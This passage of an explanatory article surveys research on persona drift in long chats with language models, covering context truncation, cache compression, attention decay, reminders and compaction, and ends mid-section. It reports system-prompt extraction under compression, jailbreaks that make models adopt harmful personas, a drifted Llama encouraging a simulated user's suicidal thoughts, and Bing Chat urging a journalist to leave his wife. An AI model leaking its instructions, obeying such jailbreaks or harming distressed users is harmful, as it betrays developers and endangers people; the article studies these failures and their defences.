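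The shift removes tokens by count, regardless of where turns begin or end, so it can cut through the middle of a message or separate a tool call from its result. A developer who needs clean boundaries can delete whole turns from the text before sending it.

According to the manual, a setting of −1 keeps the whole initial prompt. In a chat, each request usually contains the full conversation so far, so this setting would probably keep every old turn and leave only the current reply to cut. Entering the system prompt's token count instead is more precise.

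Context shift used to be on by default. In August 2025, ggerganov (2025) proposed turning it off by default, because it had been useful for models that only continued a text but now caused a lot of confusion. Chat users who had it on could lose their instructions without seeing an error, so the new default is safer for personas.

An input can also be too long before the model has written anything. In Debian's *test_ctx_shift.py*, a test file for the server, a 301-token prompt goes to a server with context shift turned on and room for 256 tokens. The server keeps only the last 173 tokens, so the model never sees the opening. The room is only 256 tokens because the server splits its 512-token context evenly between two slots for simultaneous conversations.

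### When compression weakens the prefix

Some serving software goes further and deletes entries from inside the system prompt. A provider may compress a prompt this way because it reuses that prompt for many users. The developer's request still contains the complete prompt, but the model works from only part of it.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five compression methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a "defense", which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a "directive", which set a requirement that software could check, such as the language of the reply. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then measured how well the model followed the directive and how much of the directive it revealed when a user asked it to repeat its instructions.

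When the defense came first, the models generally kept following the directive even after heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal it. At very high compression they revealed less, because too little of the directive remained to repeat. A developer who checked only whether the assistant did its main job would have missed the leak.

The methods had deleted much more of the defense than of the directive. For example, if each part has 100 tokens and StreamingLLM keeps half of the 200, it keeps the first four and the last 96. The defense comes first, so it retains only four tokens, while the directive retains 96. When the researchers put the directive first, the models quickly became worse at following it, though the results varied by method and model.

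Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that delete the same total number of entries. The first protects the key words of the defense, which told the model how to refuse and not to disclose its instructions. The second, which they call fair eviction, deletes the same proportion of each instruction, so each part in the example would keep 50 tokens. They scored the remedies by averaging the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For StreamingLLM on Llama 3, fair eviction improved the score by 0.22 and protecting key words by 0.20. For H2O, a method that keeps the tokens with the most accumulated attention, the gains were only 0.006 and 0.02, respectively.

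The experiment compressed a known prompt in advance, so it doesn't show what happens when software deletes entries during a long conversation. It also didn't measure persona. But the same uneven loss could plausibly remove a rule about medicine from a persona prompt while leaving enough of the pirate persona for the model to sound convincing.

A provider can avoid this risk by compressing the conversation but not the prefix. At about 131 KB per token, a 2,000-token prefix for Llama 3.1 8B takes up roughly 260 MB, and the server can share one copy among all conversations that begin with the same prefix.

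## Persona drift while the system prompt is still in the window

A fixed prefix ensures the model receives the system prompt with every request, but the model may still stop following it. In several experiments, models drifted from an assigned persona while the whole prompt was still in the context window, in one case after only seven exchanges. A developer who notices a change in persona therefore can't assume truncation caused it.

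### The eight-round experiment

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, ran an early test of this kind by having two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one prompt might require every reply to be in French, while the other asked for lots of joy. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a set question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A program then estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. They kept these answers out of the conversation so that the testing couldn't affect later rounds.

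The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, which covered characters, languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the chat version of Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score fell by 10%. The input for every reply began with the system prompt.

Llama 2 also gradually began to follow its partner's instructions, even though it could see only the partner's replies. A model told to speak French might become more joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful. The researchers repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions didn't cause the drift.

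Both models date from 2023, so the numbers are weak evidence about current products. The experiment is still useful because its results fit two explanations, which later work helps distinguish.

### Fading attention

Li and colleagues suggest that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows, an effect they call attention decay. They measured this in one attention head of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply.

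Attention to the system prompt drops between the model's replies, which suggests that the partner's messages weaken the prompt more than the model's own text does. Length alone would reduce the prompt's share of attention a little with every token. If a head spread its attention evenly, for example, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 5% in a 2,000-token one.

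The researchers support this with an idealised model. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The system prompt's arrows lie in a narrow cone. In the idealised model, the arrows for text the model generates stay roughly within this cone, but the user's text can widen it, so the prompt's direction becomes less dominant.

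The paper also proves that if the user's tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after slightly more than four tokens per dimension. For Llama 2 70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times the model's context window. The paper acknowledges that real messages aren't random. The proof shows how attention could fade, but it can't explain why the model drifted within eight rounds.

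A more direct test is to increase attention to the prompt and see whether the drift shrinks. The researchers' method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention on everything else to match. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and 1% becomes 10%.

Split-softmax helped Llama 2 70B follow its system prompt, though stronger settings lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, it worked as well as or better than two alternatives. The first repeated the system prompt during the conversation. The second ran the model with and without the prompt and amplified the difference. This second method worked very well in the first round but less well later.

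This result shows that attention to the prompt matters, but not that fading attention caused the drift, because making a prompt more influential should help whatever the cause. Split-softmax also did better than repeating the prompt early in a conversation but worse late, even though one might expect it to do best late, when the prompt's share of attention is smallest and the method gives it the largest relative boost.

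### Imitation of recent text

The other explanation is that the model imitates the conversation so far, both its own replies and the tone of the user's messages. One reply that is slightly out of character makes the next slightly more likely to be out of character.

As long as a model's earlier replies are in character, imitating them helps it keep the persona, so something else has to start the drift. For example, a user might ask a model playing a pirate for a spreadsheet formula, which leaves little room for pirate talk. The model's plain answer then becomes an example it can imitate in later replies.

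This explanation accounts for Llama 2's adoption of its partner's instructions better than fading attention does. Fading attention to the prompt should return a model to its trained default, with no particular tendency toward joyful replies.

Attention measurements alone can't show whether persona drift comes from attention decay or from the model imitating its recent replies. When a model attends more to those replies, it normally attends less to the system prompt, so imitation would also look like attention decay. Changing the conversation while keeping the prompt the same would be more informative.

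| Change | If fading attention causes the drift | If imitation causes the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the model's earlier replies in character, at the same length | drift continues | drift mostly disappears |
| Rewrite the user's messages in a different style, at the same length | little change | the model's style changes too |
| Add a long, neutral passage to a user's message | drift gets worse | little change |
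| Start without a system prompt | the default persona holds, because there is no prompt to lose | the default persona can still drift |

Both mechanisms could operate at once, and the results would then fall between the two columns. The first change would be the most decisive, but none of the studies here made it. Two of them provide evidence on the second and fourth changes.

### A hundred rounds with the prompt in place

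When two chatbots talk to each other, persona drift could come from the length of the conversation or from the partner's messages. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by giving every model the same fixed list of user messages. The seven models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The system prompt assigned one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. It also told the model to stay in character and not to reveal that it was an AI.

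Each conversation lasted 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In half of the experiment's conversations, the user asked the character interview questions, such as where it grew up. In the others, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a plan for a trip to Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. Each model also had the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline.

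The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full 102 rounds, and added test questions at each point. This let them ask thousands of questions without generating a new long conversation for each. Another model, Selene Mini, graded most of the answers. It also rated the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, style and consistency.

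All three ratings fell as the conversations went on. With practical requests, the ratings were significantly lower than at the start by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, the decline became significant only in the last rounds. This difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens.

Truncation can't explain any of this, because no conversation filled its model's window.

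| Model | Longest conversation (tokens) | Context window (tokens) | Share of window used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64,000 | 131,000 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75,000 | 131,000 | 57% |
| Nemotron 8B | 60,000 | 131,000 | 46% |
| Nemotron 49B | 96,000 | 131,000 | 73% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 110,000 | 262,000 | 42% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 109,000 | 262,000 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% |

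At the same rate, Gemma 3 27B would have needed about 180 rounds to fill its window. If the user made practical requests, the persona would have begun to fade long before the developer's choice of truncation rule mattered.

### Drift towards the default

As the personas faded, the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire consistently moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. After 102 rounds as Lestat, Gemma 3 27B answered a question about drugs by describing itself as "a safe and helpful AI assistant". The reader who had GPT-4 play a Keeper in 2023 described a similar return to the usual assistant voice.

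Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured this with software that finds combinations of words typical of one set of texts but not another. For Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, "Magnificent" was typical of Gemini's responses with the persona, while "As an AI" was typical of its responses without it. After the full conversations, the persona was still detectable but much less distinct, with the software finding 41% fewer such combinations than at the start (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

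Larger models kept their personas better. The researchers sorted the models into three size groups, with the smaller open models at the bottom and Gemini at the top. On questions about the character's life and expertise, each step up in size group reduced the decline over the conversation by about 18 points. The largest models still showed a significant decline.

Some of the drift made the models safer and better at following general instructions. At the start, models with a persona were more likely than the baseline to answer harmful questions, but they refused more of them as the conversation went on. They also got better at following general instructions during the interviews. A developer who measures only helpfulness and safety can therefore mistake a fading persona for progress. For example, a tutor meant to teach by asking questions may drift into giving the answers, and a student might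 rate it more highly for doing so.

The results for the personas are more reliable than the result for general instructions. One of the researchers graded samples by hand, and 94% of the ratings for replies in the conversations were within a point of Selene Mini's. For general instructions, the researcher and Selene Mini agreed only slightly more often than chance, because the two answers they were comparing were often equally good or equally bad.

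The difference between the two kinds of conversation is also evidence about what causes drift. If drift depended only on the amount of text between the prompt and the model's current reply, interviews and practical requests of equal length should have had similar effects. The difference is easier to explain if the model imitates its earlier replies, which are in character in an interview but ordinary assistant text when the user asks for recipes or travel plans.

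The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The researchers suggest that the growing history dilutes the persona description until the model's training outweighs it. Practical requests may draw more attention away from the prompt than interview questions do, but the researchers didn't measure attention. Such requests may also lead directly to plain answers, whatever the earlier replies were like.

### Drift without a system prompt

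An assigned persona tends to fade into the default, but the default persona can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined this in long conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. These conversations had no system prompt, so the study measured the persona that comes from training.

They looked for this persona in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each token. The procedure had four steps:

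1. They chose 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model acting as itself.
3. They used another model to remove answers that didn't express the character, then averaged the activations over the rest.
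4. They took the average for the default assistant and subtracted the average for all the characters that the model had fully adopted.

The result is a direction in the space of activations, called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model resembles its default self at that moment. Characters such as consultants and reviewers are near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards are near the other. A developer who asks Qwen to play a pirate is requesting one of the characters least like its default assistant.

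The researchers also looked for the main way in which the characters' activations differed from one another, and in all three models this direction closely matched the axis. This suggests that the difference between assistant and non-assistant is important in the models themselves, and wasn't created by subtracting one average from the other.

For the conversations, other AI models played users with different backgrounds. Each kind of conversation had 100 examples of up to 15 turns.

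| Subject | Movement away from the default assistant |
|---|---|
| Help with code | slight |
| Help with writing | slight |
| Emotional problems, as in therapy | large |
| Philosophical discussion of AI and its self-awareness | large |

All three models showed the same pattern, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. There was no system prompt, so at least this kind of drift must come from the conversation itself, not from fading attention to a system prompt.

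The user's latest message predicted well where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The meaning of that message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the default. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away.

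Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, much of what looks like gradual drift is a direct response to the conversation becoming more emotional or philosophical. However, the percentages probably overstate this dependence because the analysis combined all four subjects. A message about a code bug could predict a position near the default simply because coding conversations stayed there throughout.

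In one conversation, the user began by telling Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from its default persona. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

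Practical requests therefore had the same effect in both studies, pulling Qwen back from a harmful role and Lestat and Gaston away from the characters their developers had assigned. Whether that counts as recovery or drift depends on which persona the developer wants.

### Limiting movement along the axis

The researchers' method for stabilising the default persona, activation capping, intervenes only when the model moves too far from the assistant's end. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, *v* the direction of the axis with a length of 1, and *τ* the lowest position allowed. The position of *h* along the axis is the dot product *h·v*, and the method replaces *h* with

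*h* − *v* × min(*h·v* − *τ*, 0).

If the limit is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds three units in the assistant's direction and the position becomes 5. The component at a right angle to the axis stays the same.

Capping a single layer wasn't enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network. The limit was the 25th percentile of positions in the answers from the first experiment, which is roughly the default assistant's average.

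The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without meaningfully lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a reduction of that size, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still produce harmful answers.

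The evidence that capping prevents gradual drift is more limited, because it comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with capping. In one of the original conversations, Llama drifted as a simulated user became more distressed, and it ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replay used the same user messages, so it can't show how a real person would have responded to the different replies.

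Capping also keeps the model close to its default persona, so it could worsen drift when a developer has assigned a different one, such as a pirate. A similar method might hold a model near a chosen character, but the researchers didn't test one. Capping requires access to the model's activations, which hosted APIs don't normally provide.

### Whether drift settles down

In mathematical theory, the long-run behaviour of a model with a fixed prefix should depend on that prefix and not on the text that first followed it. The closest experimental evidence comes from conversations between models alone, because no person keeps adding new material.

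In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The system prompt told one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic to compare different debates.

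All the models began in a similar place, but copies of the same model then moved towards an end region typical of that model. The researchers call these regions attractors, meaning states that a system tends to move towards. Unlike absorbing states, attractors can be broad, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can never leave one.

The models had recognisably different habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the next highest model. Grok 4.1 argued back the most and agreed the least. Nemotron agreed strongly and seldom rebutted anything. Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, in which over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

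One measure the researchers use to show that models end in separate regions is weaker than it looks. It takes the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of its nearest neighbour and divides it by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance from its centre. The researchers treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the eight models scored from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score can therefore never be below 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2, which is higher than four of the eight models scored.

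A low score doesn't prove that the regions overlap, and other evidence supports the researchers' conclusion. When they repeated some debates three times with different random draws, each model ended up in a similar region each time. The models also separated in the same way when the prompt gave them the neutral role of discussant.

This only partly supports the prediction of long-run convergence. The end regions were reproducible, as the theory predicts. But 20 turns are far too few to fill these models' windows, and the researchers removed much of the opening's contribution by subtracting the average for each topic. A proper test would give one model the same system prompt with two very different opening conversations, then check whether the replies became indistinguishable.

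Debates between different models provide more evidence of imitation. On average, the two models' final replies were 24% closer together than if each had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano's replies moved about two-thirds of the way towards where its partner's usually end up, while Claude Haiku's moved only about a quarter of the way. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation more often. This resembles how Llama 2 adopted its partner's instructions, although here the partner's habits came largely from its training.

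Copies of a model with neutral roles settled at a level of support for a statement that was typical of that model. When models were assigned a side, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often drifted towards the middle, even though their system prompts still told them which side to take. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement came to support it, while Grok kept its assigned position. The models' opinions didn't become steadily more extreme.

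These results and the eight-turn experiment by Dongre and colleagues suggest that drift often levels off. In *Persistent Personas?*, the default persona also limits drift, because an assigned character can't fade any further once the model answers exactly as it would without one. But the persona ratings for practical requests never returned to where they started, so drift may level off well below what a developer would accept.

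### Bing Chat in February 2023

The best-known case of a chatbot changing character in a long conversation is hard to classify. Soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, users reported that it had become hostile or emotional. In a two-hour conversation with a *New York Times* journalist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft said on its Bing blog that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies that didn't match the intended tone. It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes responded in the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns.

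The second reason is a form of imitation, which can happen with the system prompt still in place. The first is more ambiguous. A model could lose track of the question because the history is long or because software has deleted part of it. Deletion is plausible, since in a window the size of GPT-4's first one, 15 exchanges would have only about 550 tokens each, and Bing's search results would take up some of that.

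Microsoft didn't say in its explanation how large the context window was or what happened to the hidden prompt when the window filled up. The five-turn limit doesn't help identify the cause, because a short conversation leaves less time for drift and is also less likely to overflow the window. Only a record of the exact text the model received before each strange reply could show whether its instructions were still there.

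## Restating the persona during a conversation

When a model drifts even though its persona is still in the window, developers can repeat the persona later in the conversation, closer to the text the model is about to write. How well this works depends on when the reminder comes, what it contains and whether it stays in the history.

### What a reminder costs

A program can insert a reminder of the persona every *n* exchanges, insert one only when it detects drift, or attach a short version to the latest message in every request.

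Suppose a developer adds a 150-token reminder every 10 exchanges and leaves it in the history. At 300 tokens per exchange, the reminders add 5% to the history's length. The voice assistant in the earlier budget would then have room for 84 exchanges instead of 88. Prompt caching works as usual, because each reminder stays in the history unchanged.

If the program instead attaches the reminder to the latest message and removes it after the reply, the window never holds more than one copy, and all 88 exchanges still fit. However, every request includes 150 tokens that the provider can't reuse, half as many as a whole exchange adds. Once the reminder is removed, the next request matches the previous one only up to where the reminder was, so the provider may have to process the latest exchange again. Editing the persona at the start of the prompt would require much more reprocessing.

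Detecting drift can use more tokens than it saves by avoiding reminders. To check 10 exchanges, a monitoring model has to read 3,000 tokens plus a description of the persona to decide whether to insert a 150-token reminder. Monitoring makes sense mainly if unnecessary reminders do harm. They might, because the chat model can respond to the reminder instead of the user, or exaggerate the persona right after a reminder.

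Reminders that stay in the history can also replace a fixed prefix. If the window holds 84 exchanges and every tenth is followed by a reminder, sliding-window deletion always leaves at least eight copies. But each reminder has to state the persona and its rules in full, because "Remember the persona in your system prompt" is useless once the software has deleted the system prompt.

### Timing and content compared

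*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared persona reminders in 1,200 simulated conversations. In each one, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD describing the school day, and DeepSeek V4 Flash played a friend who asked short follow-up questions. The student's persona had strong symptoms in half the conversations and moderate symptoms in the other half. The two persona prompts differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes".

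Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, the same four models rated those messages on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, without seeing the persona prompt. The average total could range from 0 to 54, and a falling score meant the student was showing fewer symptoms.

The researchers tested two ways of timing the reminders. Scheduled reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24. Drift-triggered reminders could come after any check from message 8 to message 24, if the score had moved by at least about 4.3 points from its value after the first four messages.

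They also tested three kinds of content:

- the full persona prompt, about 160 words long
- a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt
- a new instruction of two to four sentences, written by a monitoring model that compared the student's current ratings with the initial ones and saw which symptoms had faded or become too strong

They tried the new instruction only with drift-triggered timing. All three kinds of text stayed in the student's context for one reply, and the friend never saw them.

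| Intervention | Score after 4 messages | Score after 28 messages | Reduction in the rate of decline after message 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, drift-triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, drift-triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| New instruction, drift-triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

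Every intervention slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. Drift typically triggered the full persona four times and the short reminder five times, compared with three times on the schedule. One likely reason is that a trigger can respond only after the persona has changed.

The short reminder was the least effective option, and with the moderate persona it did not significantly slow the decline under either timing. Repeating the full persona worked better overall, but the advantage was modest and not statistically significant for either persona alone.

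The 87% figure for the new instruction leaves out the early part of the conversation. That student lost nearly eight points in total, about six of them before the first instruction could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the fall was about 61% smaller than with no intervention. Since no reminder came before message 8, the experiment can't show whether an earlier one would have prevented the initial loss.

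The new instructions may also have improved the score more than they improved the persona, because the monitoring model wrote them from the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to judge the result. A student who has just been told to mention fidgeting will probably get a higher rating for fidgeting, but might not be more convincing. No people rated the conversations, and the researchers didn't measure how natural they sounded or how much the monitoring cost.

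Telling a model which parts of its persona it has stopped following might plausibly work better than repeating the full persona. For a pirate persona, the reminder might be "You have used no nautical words since the spreadsheet question." A developer could test such reminders against the full persona on the same schedule, which Leins and colleagues didn't do.

The scores were still falling at message 28, whereas drift levelled off in the eight-turn experiment by Dongre and colleagues. Leins and colleagues suggest that requests in a task-based conversation may repeat clues about the goal, while the friend's questions never mentioned the persona. A real student might also describe fewer symptoms as the conversation went on, but the experiment had no real students for comparison.

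With the scheduled full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one check to the next when a reminder came between them, and fell by an average of 5.2 when none did. The second figure includes the steep initial decline, so it exaggerates the contrast. Still, the pattern suggests that a reminder's effect fades quickly once the software removes the reminder. In separate runs, sending five scheduled reminders instead of three helped only slightly.

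### Drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reminder that stays in the conversation history, using the default assistant persona in coding sessions. In a new chat, many models say they have no preferences when asked for their favourite programming language. After a long coding session, the same models may answer "Python" and defend the choice.

The researchers collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. To test a model partway through a session, they copied the context, asked a question in the copy and discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the session.

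The researchers wrote 25 questions and based their main results on five about coding and the model itself, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0, for a personal claim without hedging, to 3, for a typical assistant's disclaimer. They also asked each question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. They define the drift gap as the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session made the model answer less like its usual assistant self.

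For the main comparison, the researchers gave 23 models from 10 organisations text from the same Claude Code session, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They tested all but one of the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither a model's developer nor its status as a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has the same developer as Claude Haiku 4.5 but had a gap of −0.05.

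All these models were reading text from a session with Claude, so for most of them the test measured how readily they adopt another model's style. It doesn't show how far they would drift in their own sessions.

The change also came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. The gap shrank slightly over the course of the 57 sessions. Text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history, which suggests the models responded more to the presence of real coding work than to its length. A reminder that first appears after 10 exchanges may therefore come too late to prevent this kind of drift.

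The drift made some models' replies longer. When the researchers asked four Anthropic models for one command with no introduction, the median reply was 1.5 to 10 times as long as it was after filler, depending on the model and session. Asking for a stricter format, such as a one-word answer, prevented this in Sonnet 4.6.

The size of the gap depends on which model is the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across all 57 sessions was 0.17 with the main judge but lower with judges from other model families, down to −0.12. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted most. In runs added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

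### Compaction did not reliably reset the persona

Ding and colleagues conclude that compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary, doesn't reliably reset drift or make it worse, even though it removes text that may have caused the drift. The 57 sessions included 169 compactions, and the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019) from just before a compaction to just after it.

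The result rules out a full reset but not a partial one. It comes from Sonnet 5, whose average gap was only about 0.17, and the confidence interval is wide enough that compaction could have removed almost half of that gap. In the main session, where the drift was larger, the gap for four Anthropic models rose about as often as it fell across the first five compactions.

### The anchor and the general reset

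Ding and colleagues' reminder, which they call an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens. The user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, and the scripted reply is "Understood." The user then asks for one-line commands without an introduction, and an example of a correct reply follows. The researchers inserted the anchor once, between the coding session and the test question.

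| Model | After filler | After the session | After the session and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

The anchor raised every score well above its level after filler, even for Opus 4.1, which hadn't drifted, so it did more than return the models to their earlier behaviour. This is one reason Ding and colleagues call it a general reset of register, meaning the style and tone of the replies. The anchor's wording also makes high scores easy to get, because it states that the model has no preferences and the test questions are about its preferences.

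With Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with no reminder and 2.91 with the anchor. An exchange in the same format about unit conversions raised it to 2.00, so about a third of the anchor's improvement came from adding a fresh exchange rather than from its wording about the persona. Stating the anchor's instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question, gave an average of 2.99 without any example.

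The persona wording made no detectable difference to how often strict output formats were followed. Sonnet 5 followed them 82% of the time with no reminder, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the unit conversions.

A reminder also seems to restore only the behaviour it covers. The sentence about being an AI assistant alone restored the disclaimers but left compliance with the command format at about 30%. The example command raised compliance to about 95% but had no effect on the disclaimers. So a reminder about a persona's tone might not restore its rules.

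The anchor's effect on the persona questions lasted. With Sonnet 5, scores stayed near the maximum about 100 messages later, and repeating the anchor every 30 messages made little difference. The effect of a reminder of the session's original goal faded. Leins and colleagues found that the effects of their reminders wore off within a few messages, but they removed each reminder after one reply. Their reminders also had to sustain an assigned persona, whereas the anchor pushed models towards a default they had learned in training, which is probably easier.

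All four Anthropic models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher with the anchor near the question than with the same identity statement in the system prompt. The anchor also included the example command, so position may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports placing reminders close to the latest message.

### Relabelling the history

Developers can also reduce drift by changing how the software presents the history, without adding a reminder. When two models talk to each other, each message is one model's output and the other's input. If both receive the same transcript with fixed speaker names, either can start responding as the other speaker.

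In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) compared a shared transcript of this kind with a version rewritten from each model's viewpoint, with labels separating its own messages from its partner's. The messages and their order stayed the same. One model played a client with an assigned persona, such as an anxious student seeking advice, and the other responded. The researchers ran three conversations of up to 20 messages for each of 50 personas.

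The researchers asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again during it, then measured how much the meaning of its answers had changed. The rewritten history reduced this change in eight of nine comparisons across GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Most of the effects were small to moderate. For DeepSeek's answers about motivation, the rewritten history had no reliable effect.

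The effect on role confusion was much larger. With the shared transcript, human annotators found that a model had taken over its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the rewritten history, they found none. A model used as a judge flagged 3% to 24% of the same conversations, so the result of zero depends on the human annotators' judgement.

The role labels in ordinary chat interfaces already give most developers this protection. They can lose it if their software pastes old turns into one block of text, for example when restoring a saved conversation. Two truncation rules could then keep the same words but produce different behaviour. The conversations were too short to test truncation, but keeping the labels correct adds almost no tokens.

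### Reminders in Claude's chat product

Anthropic has used reminders in its own chat product. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the October 2025 instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 said that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", so Anthropic might add a set of reminders to the end of the person's message. Claude was to follow any relevant reminders and otherwise continue normally.

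That page can't show which reminders Anthropic sends now. In September 2026, Willison found that important parts of Claude's instructions were missing from the published version.

Some users disliked the reminders. *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, complained that people could read them in the model's visible reasoning. It said the reminders told Claude to stop praising the user's ideas, look for flaws in them and watch for symptoms of mental illness. A Substack version of the piece quotes a user whose long chats all turned into discussions about the reminders.

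In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposed inserting such text. He reported Claude's view that the insertions wouldn't work and would destroy trust and damage the interaction, though a model's opinion of its instructions is poor evidence of their effect. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should instead end the chat if it strongly suspected misuse, but he acknowledged that people inside the company might know of problems he couldn't see.

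These complaints point to a problem with late reminders, though they don't show how many users had the same experience. By the time a reminder arrives, the user and the model may have settled into a warmer tone than the instructions call for. Restoring the intended persona then looks to the user like a sudden change of character. Reminders that start early and describe a persona the model is still showing should cause less disruption. Hiding the reminders from the user would prevent conversations about them only if the model doesn't mention them in its replies.

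## Replacing deleted turns with a summary

In compaction, a model summarises old turns instead of the software deleting them. A fact from the second turn, such as a nut allergy, can then still affect the two-hundredth. But summaries tend to preserve the state of the work better than the rules for doing it, so a persona or a standing instruction can be lost while the conversation seems to continue normally.

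### How compaction works

Compaction usually takes four steps:

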